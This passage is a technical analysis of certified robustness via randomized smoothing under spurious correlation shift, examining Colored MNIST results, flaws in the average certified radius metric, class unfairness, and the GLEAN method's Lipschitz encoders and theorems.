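| Consistency | 10.7 | 10.7 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 0.0997 |

With σ = 0.12, Gaussian training gives 18.1% accuracy, close to the 17.1% that Arjovsky and colleagues measured for an ordinary ERM network. More noise moves all four methods closer to the 10% accuracy of the color rule, probably because noise hides a digit's shape before its color.

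The ranking of the methods by ACR means little, since SmoothAdv has the highest ACR at σ = 0.12 and the lowest at σ = 0.25. Qiao and colleagues leave out the variation between runs on the grounds that it is far smaller than the gaps between methods, but the four ACRs at σ = 0.12 differ by only 0.006. SmoothAdv's lead in accuracy is larger, but it may not come from recognizing digits, since random answers would also raise accuracy toward 50%.

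### The comparison with plain MNIST

To introduce the problem, the same paper compares Colored MNIST with uncolored MNIST at σ = 0.25. Accuracy is 21.01% and ACR is 0.07 on Colored MNIST, compared with 72.03% and 0.37 on uncolored MNIST.

An accuracy of 72.03% would be very poor for ordinary digit recognition. Zhai and colleagues report 99% accuracy and an ACR of 0.887 on the usual ten-class task, with Gaussian training at the same σ. The plain digits in the comparison therefore probably carried the two labels of Colored MNIST, including the 25% label noise. If so, no classifier could be expected to exceed 75%, and this score would be close to the best possible.

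Label noise does not explain the low ACR as easily. Dividing ACR by accuracy gives the mean radius of the correct answers, which is 0.51 for the plain digits here and 0.90 for those of Zhai and colleagues. A network that always predicted the more likely label would still have consistent votes and large radii. Perhaps the network memorized some of the flipped labels, which would leave small regions around training images where it predicts the wrong label. The simpler architecture may also have contributed.

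The comparison uses two networks trained on different data, so it measures the effect of adding a misleading color in both training and testing, not the effect of moving one network to a new domain. The 21.01% accuracy also differs from the 11.7% in the paper's fuller results for Gaussian training at σ = 0.25, although the ACRs match, since 0.0744 rounds to 0.07. The higher accuracy may have been measured on images without noise, but the paper does not specify this.

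### Certified accuracy as a weighted average of groups

The fall from 95% to 5% in the simplified Waterbirds is a special case of a general formula. Write w_g for the share of test images in group g, and c_g(r) for the certified accuracy within that group. Then

certified accuracy at r = Σ_g w_g · c_g(r).

If the images within each group have the same distribution in two domains, c_g(r) is the same in both, and only the weights differ. Colored MNIST satisfies this condition because color depends only on the final label and a random flip. Among green images with label 1, for example, the mix of digits is the same in every domain.

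The four groups reduce to two sets here, because the two labels are equally common. Let m(r) be the certified accuracy on images whose color matches the label, and k(r) the certified accuracy on the others. Then

- pooled training domains: 0.85 · m(r) + 0.15 · k(r)
- test domain: 0.10 · m(r) + 0.90 · k(r)

The ACR is the same kind of average, but it uses the mean radius in each set instead of m and k, counting wrong answers as zero.

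If every image gets the largest radius that CERTIFY can return (0.457 at σ = 0.12 and 0.953 at σ = 0.25), the color rule has m = 1 and k = 0 at all radii up to that maximum, because it is right on every matching image and wrong on all others.

| Share of images whose color matches the label | Certified accuracy at every radius up to the maximum | ACR at σ = 0.12 | ACR at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
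| 90% | 90% | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| 85% | 85% | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.046 | 0.095 |

From the first row to the last, ACR falls by a factor of nine. No radius has changed.

The assumption of maximal radii is realistic. A simple color rule subtracts the sum of the green channel from the sum of the red channel and takes the sign of the result. This rule is linear. Cohen and colleagues proved that smoothing doesn't change the predictions of a linear two-class classifier, and that the formula for R then gives the exact distance to the boundary. The average pixel brightness of an MNIST digit is about 0.13, so the red channel of a typical red digit sums to about 102, and the distance to the boundary is 102/√1568, or 2.6. (It is about 1.3 if the images are shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, as is common for this dataset.) Noise with σ = 0.25 would have to shift the result by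 more than ten standard deviations to change the prediction. All 100,000 noisy copies of a typical digit would therefore get the same prediction, and CERTIFY would return its maximum radius. Only very thin or faint digits would get a smaller one.

### The Consistency rows

Consistency training scores almost exactly the same as this color rule. Its certified accuracy stays between 10.3% and 12.1% at σ = 0.12, and between 10.1% and 10.7% at σ = 0.25. Its ACRs are 0.0488 and 0.0997, compared with 0.046 and 0.095 calculated for the rule. At σ = 0.25, the mean radius of the correct answers is 0.93, just below the maximum of 0.953.

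The Consistency networks therefore probably classify almost every image by color, with a near-maximal radius whether the answer is right or wrong. I infer this from the scores, since Qiao and colleagues do not report answers by color. It fits the objective, whose agreement term is easiest to satisfy with a feature that noise barely affects. The small excess over 10% could come from a few images that the networks classify by shape. It could also be chance, if only a sample of the test images was certified and color matched the label slightly more often in that sample.

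Abstentions probably contribute little to the low certified accuracy, because CERTIFY abstains only when the votes are almost tied, and Consistency training discourages close votes. Even on ImageNet, a smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues abstained on only 1% of the images when it used 10,000 noisy copies for each prediction.

At σ = 0.25, the calculated color rule would have a higher ACR than Gaussian training, MACER and SmoothAdv, although it is wrong on 90% of the test images. At σ = 0.12, it would tie with Gaussian training, whose certified accuracy starts at 18.1% and drops to 6.0%. The two certified accuracy curves cross, but the areas under them happen to be equal.

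### Wrong answers and small radii

Qiao and colleagues give two reasons why ACR falls in a new domain: the classifier makes more mistakes, and its decisions become less certain because color and shape can point to different labels. A change of domain cannot alter the votes on a given image, so the second reason applies only because images with conflicting color and shape become more common. On Colored MNIST, they make up 32.5% of the pooled training images and 70% of the test images.

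A smaller certified radius when color disagrees with shape could by itself greatly reduce certified accuracy. For example, a network that always classifies by shape might have a radius of 0.4 when color agrees with shape and 0.1 when it does not. Its accuracy would be 75% in every domain, but its certified accuracy at radius 0.25 would be 64% on the pooled training data and 7.5% at test. Its average certified radius (ACR) would fall from 0.27 to 0.10.

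If the four methods had failed in this way, their certified accuracy at r = 0 would have stayed near 75%. It was instead between 11% and 27%, and most of the loss came from wrong answers.

Three of the methods also have many small radii. At σ = 0.12, SmoothAdv has a certified accuracy of 1.3% at r = 0.45. Color matches the label on 10% of the test images, so SmoothAdv certifies at most 13% of these images at that radius. With 25% label noise, shape contradicts color on only a quarter of these images, so conflict with shape cannot explain all the failures. On at least 62% of these images, color and shape agree on the correct label and SmoothAdv still does not reach a radius of 0.45.

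These small radii would appear in the training domains too. The same reasoning gives upper limits for certified accuracy at r = 0.45 on the pooled training mix, because a test score below 10% limits m(r):

| Method, σ = 0.12 | Certified accuracy at 0.45, test domain | Most it could be on the training mix |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 6.0% | 51% |
| MACER | 1.9% | 16% |
| SmoothAdv | 1.3% | 11% |
| Consistency | 10.3% | 85% |

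The low scores of MACER and SmoothAdv at large radii are thus partly due to the trained networks themselves rather than the color reversal. For Consistency, the reversal could account for almost the whole gap between 10% and a possible 85%.

At smaller radii, the networks classify some images correctly against their color. SmoothAdv's 27.2% at r = 0 means that it classified at least 17.2% of the test images correctly even though their color pointed to the wrong label. This minimum falls to 0.5% at r = 0.20 and is zero from r = 0.25 on. For Gaussian training, it is already zero at r = 0.20. The scores give no evidence that the networks classify images correctly against their color at large radii, except perhaps for the few extra images in the Consistency rows.

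It is unclear whether correct answers have smaller radii on Colored MNIST than on plain MNIST, because their mean radius depends on which accuracy is used to calculate it. The reported accuracy of 21.01% gives a mean of about 0.33, while the 11.7% from the fuller results gives 0.64. The mean on plain MNIST is 0.51.

### Two missing measurements

The paper does not give the certified accuracy of the same smoothed classifiers on held-out images from the training domains. Together with the test score, that number would determine both m(r) and k(r). For example, if the Gaussian-trained network with σ = 0.12 had 84% accuracy on those images, its 18.1% test accuracy would imply 97% accuracy on matching images and 9% on the others. Without the held-out accuracy, many pairs of values fit the test score. We also can't tell how much certified accuracy each network had before the colors were reversed.

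The share of images certified with a wrong answer is also missing. CERTIFY had already computed a radius for every wrong answer on which it did not abstain, but certified accuracy and ACR discard those radii. An image that does not count toward certified accuracy at 0.45 may have a smaller radius or a radius of at least 0.45 around the wrong answer. For the color rule in the test domain, the share of images with a radius of at least 0.45 around the wrong answer would be 90%.

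### Why a certificate does not test reliance on color

A larger radius would not help, because changing a digit's color is an enormous change by the ℓ2 norm. Let s be the pixel values of the digit and N their norm. The red image has s in the red channel and zeros in the green one, and the green image has the reverse. Recoloring subtracts s from one channel and adds it to the other, so the distance between the two images is

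√(N² + N²) = √2 · N.

A typical 28 × 28 MNIST digit has an ℓ2 norm N of about 9, and its red and green copies are about 13 apart. That distance is 28 times the largest radius CERTIFY can return at σ = 0.12, which is 0.457, and 14 times the largest at σ = 0.25. Even a thin digit with only 20 fully bright pixels has a norm of 4.5, and its two copies are 6.3 apart. During training, SmoothAdv attacks with an ε of 1 or 2, the values in the models Zhai and colleagues used for comparison on CIFAR-10, are also too small to turn a typical red digit green.

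Certificates large enough to cover a change of color would be useless. Take a red 7 with norm N and any other red digit whose pixels t have a norm of at most N. Pixel values are never negative, so the product s · t is not negative either, and

‖s − t‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖t‖² − 2 s · t ≤ 2N².

A red digit whose norm is no larger than that of a red 7 is at least as close to the red 7 as the 7's green copy is. Any ball around the red 7 that contains the green copy therefore also contains every red 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 of equal or smaller norm. A classifier certified on that ball would have to give all of them the same label as the 7.

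A direct test, which takes much less computation, is to recolor each test digit, run the smoothed classifier on the original and recolored copies, and count how often the answer changes. The answer always changes for the color rule and never changes for a classifier that uses only shape.

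## What a constant classifier scores, and what the average certified radius rewards

A constant classifier gives the same answer for every input, so recoloring a digit never changes its answer. It also gets a respectable score on the reversed colors. Suppose it returns label 1 for every image. All 100,000 noisy copies of an image get label 1, so CERTIFY returns its largest radius, and the answer is right for the half of the test set that has label 1. Certified accuracy is therefore 50% at every radius up to the largest, which is 0.457 for σ = 0.12 and 0.953 for σ = 0.25. The ACR is half the largest radius, or 0.229 and 0.476 respectively.

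None of the four methods that Qiao and colleagues tested on reversed colors reached a quarter of these ACRs. Their network for uncolored digits had an ACR of 0.37 at σ = 0.25, which is also below the constant classifier's if its test set had the same two labels.

Any two-class study of shift should report the constant classifier's scores alongside its own. A method can greatly improve its ACR or accuracy without recognizing shape. For example, GLEAN's ACR at σ = 0.12 is nearly five times that of the best of the four methods but only 8% above the constant classifier's. A small drop between domains doesn't prove learning either, because the constant classifier's scores stay the same as long as the labels stay equally common. Its ACR can be calculated without an experiment by multiplying the share of the most common label by the largest certifiable radius. With ten equally common classes and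 σ = 0.25, this gives only 0.095, while Gaussian training reaches 0.486 on CIFAR-10, which may be why papers on ordinary benchmarks leave out the constant classifier.

The comparison also helps interpret results on DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. Qiao and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 27.0% for Consistency training at all ten radii from 0 to 0.45. The ACR of 0.1234 is 27% of the largest possible radius, so nearly every correct prediction had that radius. A constant classifier would produce this pattern if 27% of the test images had its label, but so would a network that followed a single cue that noise cannot hide. Scores for each label would help distinguish the two.

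A constant classifier that predicts the majority class can also have a high certified accuracy. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) argues that such a classifier must also be correct and certified to score well, but it is both on every example of the majority class. If 90% of network traffic were harmless, a detector that never raised an alarm would have a certified accuracy of 90%.

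### More samples, different winner

Sun and colleagues proved that a constant classifier can reach any ACR, however large, if CERTIFY uses enough noisy copies. Take a test set with K classes. The most common class makes up at least 1/K of it, and a classifier that always returns this class gets the largest radius on all of those images. With n noisy copies per image,

ACR ≥ (σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

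As n grows, α^(1/n) approaches 1 and the right-hand side grows without limit. It passes a target M once n exceeds ln α / ln Φ(MK/σ). (The published proof has this fraction upside down, which does not affect the theorem.)

The growth is extremely slow. Doubling the constant classifier's ACR at σ = 0.12, from 0.229 to 0.457, would take more than 500 trillion noisy copies per image. The theorem therefore matters less in practice than an example that Sun and colleagues give with it. They compare the constant classifier, on two equally common classes, with a classifier that labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image correctly. The second classifier is right on the whole test set. At σ = 1 and α = 0.001 the ACRs are as follows, where the last row comes from the formulas for CERTIFY:

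| Noisy copies per image | Constant classifier | Classifier with 90% of votes right on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The lead changes twice by n = 200, and after that the constant classifier stays ahead. Sun and colleagues regard this ranking as plainly wrong. It has some justification, though, because against perturbations of norm 2 the constant classifier is provably right on half the images, while the second classifier has no certificates. ACR gives all radii equal weight, including those that don't matter to anyone.

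*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) also studies how ACR depends on n. It expresses ACR as an average over the distribution of p_A in the dataset and estimates how much a finite n reduces ACR. That distribution varies with the model and data and does not seem to follow any standard form.

### The last few votes

The constant classifier does so well because the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) rises steeply as p_A approaches 1. Its slope is σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)), where φ is the standard normal density. The slope is 2.5σ at p_A = 0.5, about 38σ at 0.99 and about 300σ at 0.999, and it passes 1,000σ before CERTIFY reaches its largest radius. Sun and colleagues calculate that raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Raising p_A from 0 to 0.49 on an image adds nothing to ACR.

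Here p_A is the share of noisy copies that get the right label. Sun and colleagues call an image easy if this share is above one half and hard if it is below. A method can therefore raise ACR by pushing p_A close to one on easy images and neglecting the hard ones. The steep slope does not prove that methods do this, since the last few noisy copies may also be the most difficult to classify correctly, and most methods do not train on ACR directly.

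To find out, Sun and colleagues compared existing methods on CIFAR-10, including two not yet discussed here. SmoothMix calibrates the smoothed classifier's confidence, and CAT-RS uses different losses for easy and hard images. The last column below gives the average gradient norm of easy images divided by that of hard ones. An image's gradient norm measures how strongly it influences the network's weights during training. All results are for σ = 0.5.

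| Method | ACR | Certified accuracy at r = 0 | at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.75 | Gradient, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% | 0.45 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 12.9% | 1.00 |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 16.0% | 0.78 |
| SmoothMix | 0.738 | 60.6% | 49.3% | 37.6% | 20.5% | 0.99 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 4.28 |

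Every method with a higher ACR than Gaussian training classifies fewer images correctly. The distributions of p_A show the same trade-off, with the newer methods having more images with p_A near 1 than Gaussian training does, but also more with p_A near 0.

The gradients are weaker evidence. The ratio of 4.28 comes from the one method designed to treat easy and hard images differently, and the other three methods have ratios between 0.78 and 1.00. Consistency has a higher ACR than SmoothAdv but a lower ratio. Still, all four methods put relatively more weight on easy images than Gaussian training does.

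### A record built on easy images

Sun and colleagues then deliberately neglected the hard images. They used Gaussian training for the first 60 or 70 of 150 passes through the data, then discarded every training image whose p_A was below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. This left 91% of the training set at σ = 0.25, 80% at σ = 0.5 and 58% at σ = 1.0. From then on, they sampled images with large radii more often. They also replaced the random noise with noise of the same norm that made the base classifier err, so that the network could still learn from easy images.

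The resulting ACRs were 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 at the three noise levels, compared with 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS, the best earlier method. Only the 0.844 is a clear record. At σ = 0.25, three repeated runs averaged 0.561, slightly below CAT-RS.

Discarding images accounted for a small part of the gain. At σ = 0.5, the other two changes alone gave an ACR of 0.741. Discarding alone at σ = 0.5 left accuracy at 68.4%, about the same as the 68.7% for Gaussian training in the table, which suggests that the network would not have learned most of those images anyway. At σ = 1.0, however, accuracy fell from 51.5% to 46.8%.

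These experiments show that a high ACR does not require progress on the whole dataset. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the progress still has some value, because certified accuracy at large radii did improve. They object to treating ACR as decisive. Of the 13 papers they reviewed from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024, seven claimed the best result so far based on ACR alone.

In place of ACR, they propose publishing the whole distribution of p_A, estimated with a large n such as 100,000. One model counts as better than another only if, for every p from 0.5 to 1, it has a larger share of images with p_A of at least p. Readers can also use the distribution to calculate results for other settings without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1, n = 100 and α = 0.01 requires a p_A of at least 0.81. In the model that Sun and colleagues trained,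 31.6% of the images reach that value, so the expected certified accuracy is 31.6%. Often neither of two models is better by this standard. Certified accuracy curves can cross, which is why Qiao and colleagues prefer ACR, but users can learn from a crossing which model suits which radius.

The proposal does not help against spurious features. On the pooled training data of Colored MNIST, the color rule has p_A near 1 on 85% of the images, while a perfect shape rule can be right on at most 75%. So the color rule is the better model at every p.

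### Unequal treatment of classes

Smoothing can also favor some classes over others. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) attribute this to the shape of a class's decision region, the set of inputs that the base classifier assigns to the class. Suppose the region is a ball of radius R in d dimensions. Gaussian noise has a typical norm of σ√d. Once this exceeds R, most noisy copies of even the ball's center land outside the ball, so with two classes the smoothed classifier never predicts that class. For R = 1, this happens at σ = 0.651 in 3 dimensions and at σ = 0.141 in 50.

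Mohapatra and colleagues show that, with two classes, enough noise also shrinks a region that stretches to infinity if the region fits inside a cone. A half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, keeps its size. The boundary of the simple color rule is flat, so smoothing leaves it unchanged. An accurate boundary between digit shapes is curved, and smoothing may degrade it. Smoothed classifiers might therefore rely more on color than on shape even if training treated both cues alike.

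On CIFAR-10, Mohapatra and colleagues measured the accuracy of smoothed classifiers for each class. With base classifiers trained on noisy images, the averages were:

| σ | Lowest class accuracy | Highest class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% |

Without noise in training, the smoothed classifier came close to a constant one. At σ = 0.5, more than three quarters of the classes had an accuracy of zero, while the best class had 98%. Training on noise expands the compact regions, which offsets only part of the shrinkage. Using 10 or 25 noisy copies of each training image, instead of one, mostly narrowed the gap between the best and worst classes a little. With 50 copies the gap widened again, and accuracy at σ = 0.5 ranged from 0% to 87% across classes.

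The classes that lose out tend to be those that are already hard to classify. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, found that randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10 had high error rates for cats and dogs and low ones for cars and ships, both with and without perturbations. Adversarial training showed a similar pattern, raising the error on unperturbed cats from 11.3% to 34.8%, but on unperturbed cars only from 1.8% to 6.1%.

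One explanation uses two classes of points drawn from Gaussian distributions, one compact and one spread out. The best linear boundary already makes more errors on the spread-out class. Training against perturbations amounts to moving the two classes closer together before drawing the boundary. The best boundary then shifts further toward the spread-out class, which raises errors on that class and lowers them on the compact one.

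Robustness also differs between groups that do not correspond to the labels. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) trained networks to estimate age from photographs of faces and compared certified radii by race. Across all their models, predictions tended to be less robust for faces recorded as Black and more robust for faces recorded as Asian. However, smoothed radii are a rough guide to the original network's robustness. In a simple model where they could calculate exact distances to the decision boundary, the smoothed radii and the exact distances agreed on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in only 101 of 151 cases.

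In *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to raise the certified accuracy of the worst class. They prove an upper limit on the worst class's error that grows with the largest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier mistakes each class for each other one. Their training penalty puts extra weight on the mistakes that increase this eigenvalue most. In practice they compute the largest singular value instead, which for two classes is the larger of the two error rates. The largest eigenvalue would be zero for a constant classifier.

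Ten passes of further training with this penalty raised the worst class's certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 32% to 42% (CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25), while overall certified accuracy stayed at 60.0%. At σ = 0.5 and radius 1.0, the worst class rose from 2% to 4%. Jin and colleagues tested 50 images per class, so each image accounts for two percentage points and the ten-point gain corresponds to only five images. The direction of the effect is consistent across their settings, but its size is uncertain.

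Scores by class would still not reveal the color rule, which is equally accurate on both labels. Scores by group would. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) judges a classifier by its error on the worst group. For Colored MNIST, the accuracies in each group are:

| Classifier | Label 1, red | Label 1, green | Label 0, green | Label 0, red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always label 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
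| Color rule | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Perfect shape rule | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

These figures are the same in every domain. The same breakdown at larger radii would show whether a network's certificates, too, depend on color.

### Are the hard images the ones that contradict color?

If a network has begun to rely on color, its hard training images are those whose color conflicts with their label. Relying on color hurts its predictions only on these images, so methods that neglect hard images may strengthen that reliance. Nobody appears to have tested this hypothesis with smoothed classifiers.

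The discarding step of Sun and colleagues shows how this could happen. Color conflicts with the label on 15% of the pooled training images of Colored MNIST. A network that follows color has a p_A near zero on these images, so the step would discard them. Color would then match the label on every remaining image, while shape would match it on only 75%. Invariant risk minimization could not correct this, because color would predict the label equally well in both training domains.

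The outcome depends on what the network has learned by then. If it relies on shape, the hard images are the 25% whose labels contradict the digit, and removing them would make shape predict the remaining labels perfectly. The network probably learns color first, since *Beyond Invariance* (2022) describes color as easier to recognize than shape.

Results from two other papers fit the hypothesis but do not test it, and neither involves certified radii. In the experiments of *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022), networks performed better under a changed correlation when more of their training digits had random colors, so removing such images could plausibly make them perform worse. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) shows that a linear model makes more errors on a minority group as its weight on the spurious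 feature increases.

On reversed colors, consistency training was less accurate than Gaussian training at both noise levels, as the hypothesis predicts, but SmoothAdv was more accurate at both. A direct test would be to train a network with each method and compare p_A between training images whose color matches the label and those whose color conflicts with it. If the hypothesis is right, p_A on the conflicting images will be lower for methods that put more weight on easy images than for Gaussian training.

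## GLEAN: smoothing on features meant to be stable across domains

Qiao and colleagues proposed GLEAN to handle the reversed colors on which the four methods described earlier failed. GLEAN adds noise to features that a network computes from the image, instead of to the pixels. If those features describe the digit's shape and leave out its color, a change in the color correlation should not affect the answer, and a certificate for the features can be converted into one for the image. GLEAN's certified accuracy at small radii is far higher than that of the other methods. However, its two theorems prove less than the paper claims.

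### Training an encoder to leave out the spurious feature

The method starts from a causal graph with five variables: the domain D, the image X, the label Y, the causal factors C and the non-causal factors S. C stands for the core features and S for the spurious ones. Qiao and colleagues assume that

P^d(Y given C) = P^d′(Y given C) for any two domains d and d′.

On Colored MNIST, this means that a 7 has the same chance of being labeled 1 in every domain. C is not observed directly, so the network has to infer it from the image.

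This assumption leads to a formula that computes the label's probability given the whole image by determining C from the image and then applying the stable P(Y given C). The formula also requires that the image carry no information about the label beyond C. The original Colored MNIST violates this condition because color depends on the noisy final label and so adds information that the digit's shape does not give.

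GLEAN splits the network in two. The encoder Ψ turns an image x into a list of numbers z = Ψ(x), the encoding. The classifier β, the network's last linear layer, turns z into a label. Qiao and colleagues train both parts together with the IRMv1 penalty. They start the penalty's weight λ at 1 so that the network first learns some useful features, then raise it to 10,000 on all three of their datasets. On Colored MNIST, they raise it after 100 of 500 passes through the data. They also add Gaussian noise to z during training so that β learns to classify noisy encodings.

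Only the IRM penalty works against color. GLEAN therefore inherits the known failures of IRM, such as those that Kamath and colleagues found.

### Layers that cannot stretch distances

An attacker changes pixels, not encodings, so a certificate for z is useful only with a limit on how far a small change to the image can move z. Ψ is *L-Lipschitz* if

‖Ψ(x) − Ψ(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all images x and x′.

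The constants of a network's layers multiply. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, that this product is usually a very pessimistic estimate for an ordinary network. If each of ten layers can double some distance, the product is 1,024, even if no change to an image is doubled ten times in a row. The common solution is to give every layer a constant of 1, so the product is also 1.

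The constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can lengthen a vector. An orthogonal matrix leaves all lengths unchanged, so its constant is 1. GLEAN makes one from unrestricted weights W with the *Cayley transform*:

A = W − Wᵀ, Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

If W has rows (1, 0.7) and (0.2, 3), then A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and Q has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by 53 degrees. Q maps the vector (3, 4) to (−1.4, 4.8), and both have length 5. Q remains orthogonal however training changes W. For convolutional layers, the matrix inverse would take too long, so GLEAN applies the transform separately to each frequency of the layer's Fourier transform.

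Between the linear layers, GLEAN uses *GroupSort*, which divides the values into small groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, (3, 1, −2, 5) becomes (1, 3, −2, 5). Sorting preserves a vector's length and never moves two vectors further apart, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The more common ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it can shorten vectors. In *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, Zeng, Su and Huang (2021) give this as a reason to prefer GroupSort, because the training signal would fade as it passed back through many ReLU layers.

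Another way to keep the constant at 1 is to start from orthogonal weights and use an optimizer that moves only to other orthogonal weights. A penalty during training can also push the weights toward orthogonal matrices, but Brau and colleagues note that it normally gets them only close, which is not enough for a proof. Standard attention layers, the basis of most large language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant.

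These layers make it hard to leave out color. The red and green copies of a typical digit are about 13 apart, and a rotation preserves that distance. GroupSort or a layer with fewer outputs than inputs can bring them closer. If neither does, color remains in z, and β has to discard it.

### From noisy encodings to a radius for the image

To certify an image, GLEAN encodes it once, adds noise to the encoding z 100,000 times and counts β's predictions. Cohen and colleagues' formula then gives a radius R_z for the encoding. A change to the image smaller than R_z/L moves the encoding by less than R_z, so it cannot change the prediction.

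Suppose σ is 0.12 and β outputs "1" for 99,000 of the 100,000 noisy encodings, which gives R_z = 0.275. The certified radius for the image is also 0.275 if L = 1, but 0.137 if L = 2. If three layers could each double distances, L would be 8 and the radius would be 0.034.

Zeng and colleagues published this certificate in 2021, though Qiao and colleagues do not cite them. Zeng's group wanted to save time, since only the part of the network after the noise has to run 100,000 times. On CIFAR-10, with half of the network's blocks made orthogonal, certifying an image at σ = 0.25 took 7.9 seconds instead of 11.2. They also showed that a larger L brings no benefit, because a 1-Lipschitz encoder can do the same as an L-Lipschitz one if the image's pixel values are multiplied by L, and dividing the radius by L cancels the gain.

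In the network that Qiao and colleagues describe, the noise is unnecessary at certification. β is linear and there are two labels, so smoothing does not change its answers, and R_z is the exact distance from z to β's flat boundary. This is the same result that applied to the simple color rule. Write v for the difference between the two labels' weights in β and b for the difference between their offsets. The distance is

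|v · z + b| / ‖v‖,

which needs no sampling. It amounts to the usual certificate for a Lipschitz network, which Brau and colleagues give as the gap between the two highest scores, divided by L√2. Sampling only adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of error and a maximum radius of 3.81σ. As described, then, GLEAN is a Lipschitz network trained with the IRM penalty and noisy encodings. The sampling would matter if β had several layers.

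### Noise on the encoding or on the image

Theorem 2 is supposed to convert the radius on the encoding into a radius on the image, but it defines a different smoothed classifier from the one the method uses. The theorem's classifier returns the most frequent output of β(Ψ(x + η)), where the noise η is added to the image. The method and the calculation of R_z both use β(Ψ(x) + η), where the noise is added to the encoding. Both the published conference paper and the longer version contain this mismatch.

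A one-dimensional example shows that the theorem is false as printed. Let the image be a single number, let Ψ(x) = |x|, which is 1-Lipschitz, and let β output A if z is at most 0.06 and B otherwise. Take x = 0 and σ = 0.12.

- With noise on the encoding, z + η is at most 0.06 with probability 69%. The answer is A, with a radius of 0.06.
- With noise on the image, |x + η| is at most 0.06 with probability 38%. The answer is B.

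Theorem 2 would guarantee the prediction A for every change smaller than 0.06, but the classifier it defines already predicts B on the unchanged image.

The fix is to define the classifier with noise on the encoding, as Zeng and colleagues did. The proof in the longer version of the GLEAN paper is about that classifier, and it is correct once the definition matches. The published scores are also valid if the code applies the noise at the point described in the paper's method.

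### What the cross-domain theorem proves

Theorem 1 applies the result of Cohen and colleagues to the encoding. The theorem also includes the claim that, for any two domains, the smoothed classifier gives the encodings z^d and z^d′ the same label under every perturbation smaller than R_z. Qiao and colleagues explain that this claim is meant for two images with the same encoding. In that case it is true but trivial, because the smoothed classifier gets the same input twice.

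The proof is meant to apply more broadly, to any two images from different domains that have the same prediction. It assumes, without justification, that noise does not change the distribution of β's outputs, which would make the two images' vote shares equal. Suppose one encoding is 0.30 from β's boundary and the other is 0.05 from it, on the same side. At σ = 0.12, the predicted label gets 99% of the votes for the first and 66% for the second. A perturbation of 0.1 could change the prediction for the second but not the first. The assumption that P(Y given C) is stable does not justify treating the vote shares as equal, since it concerns how often labels occur in the data, not where a trained network places its encodings.

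The certificate implies that if the encodings of two images are a distance e apart, and e is smaller than R_z for one of them, then the other gets the same prediction, with a radius of at least R_z − e. Red and green copies of a digit are far apart in pixels, but a good encoder might place them very close together. The certificate would then cover the change of color for that digit. Measuring the distance between the two encodings would test this, but Qiao and colleagues do not report such distances.

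Neither theorem requires the encoder to have found the core feature. Both are stated for a causal encoder, but the proofs use only its Lipschitz constant and the votes. The color rule described earlier meets the conditions of both theorems. Its encoder is the red sum minus the green sum, divided by √1568 to make it 1-Lipschitz, and its β takes the sign of the result. Two digits from different domains with the same encoding get the same prediction and the same radius, although the rule is wrong on 90% of the test images.

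Whether GLEAN's encoder captures shape is thus a question for experiments.

### Three datasets with the same reversal

Besides Colored MNIST, Qiao and colleagues used CelebA and DomainNet. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs with 40 recorded attributes per face. The task is to tell whether the person is smiling, and the spurious feature is blond hair, which mostly goes with not smiling in training and with smiling at test. On DomainNet, the task is to tell animals from vehicles. In training, most animals are clipart and most vehicles are sketches, and at test this is reversed.

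| Dataset | Images in each training domain | Images in the test domain | Spurious feature agrees with the label, training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 25,000 | 10,000 | 80% and 90% | 10% |
| CelebA | 10,000 | 4,000 | 90% and 80% | 10% |
| DomainNet | 1,000 | 200 | 90% and 80% | 10% |

Here "agrees" means that the spurious feature predicts the correct label under the rule that holds in training. All three datasets have the same correlation shift of 0.75, and the two labels are equally common everywhere. Researchers often use DomainNet to test classifiers on unseen styles, but in this experiment both styles occur in training.

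The certified accuracies at σ = 0.12 are given below in percent. On Colored MNIST, the other four methods scored at most 27.2%, as reported earlier.

| Dataset and method | r = 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
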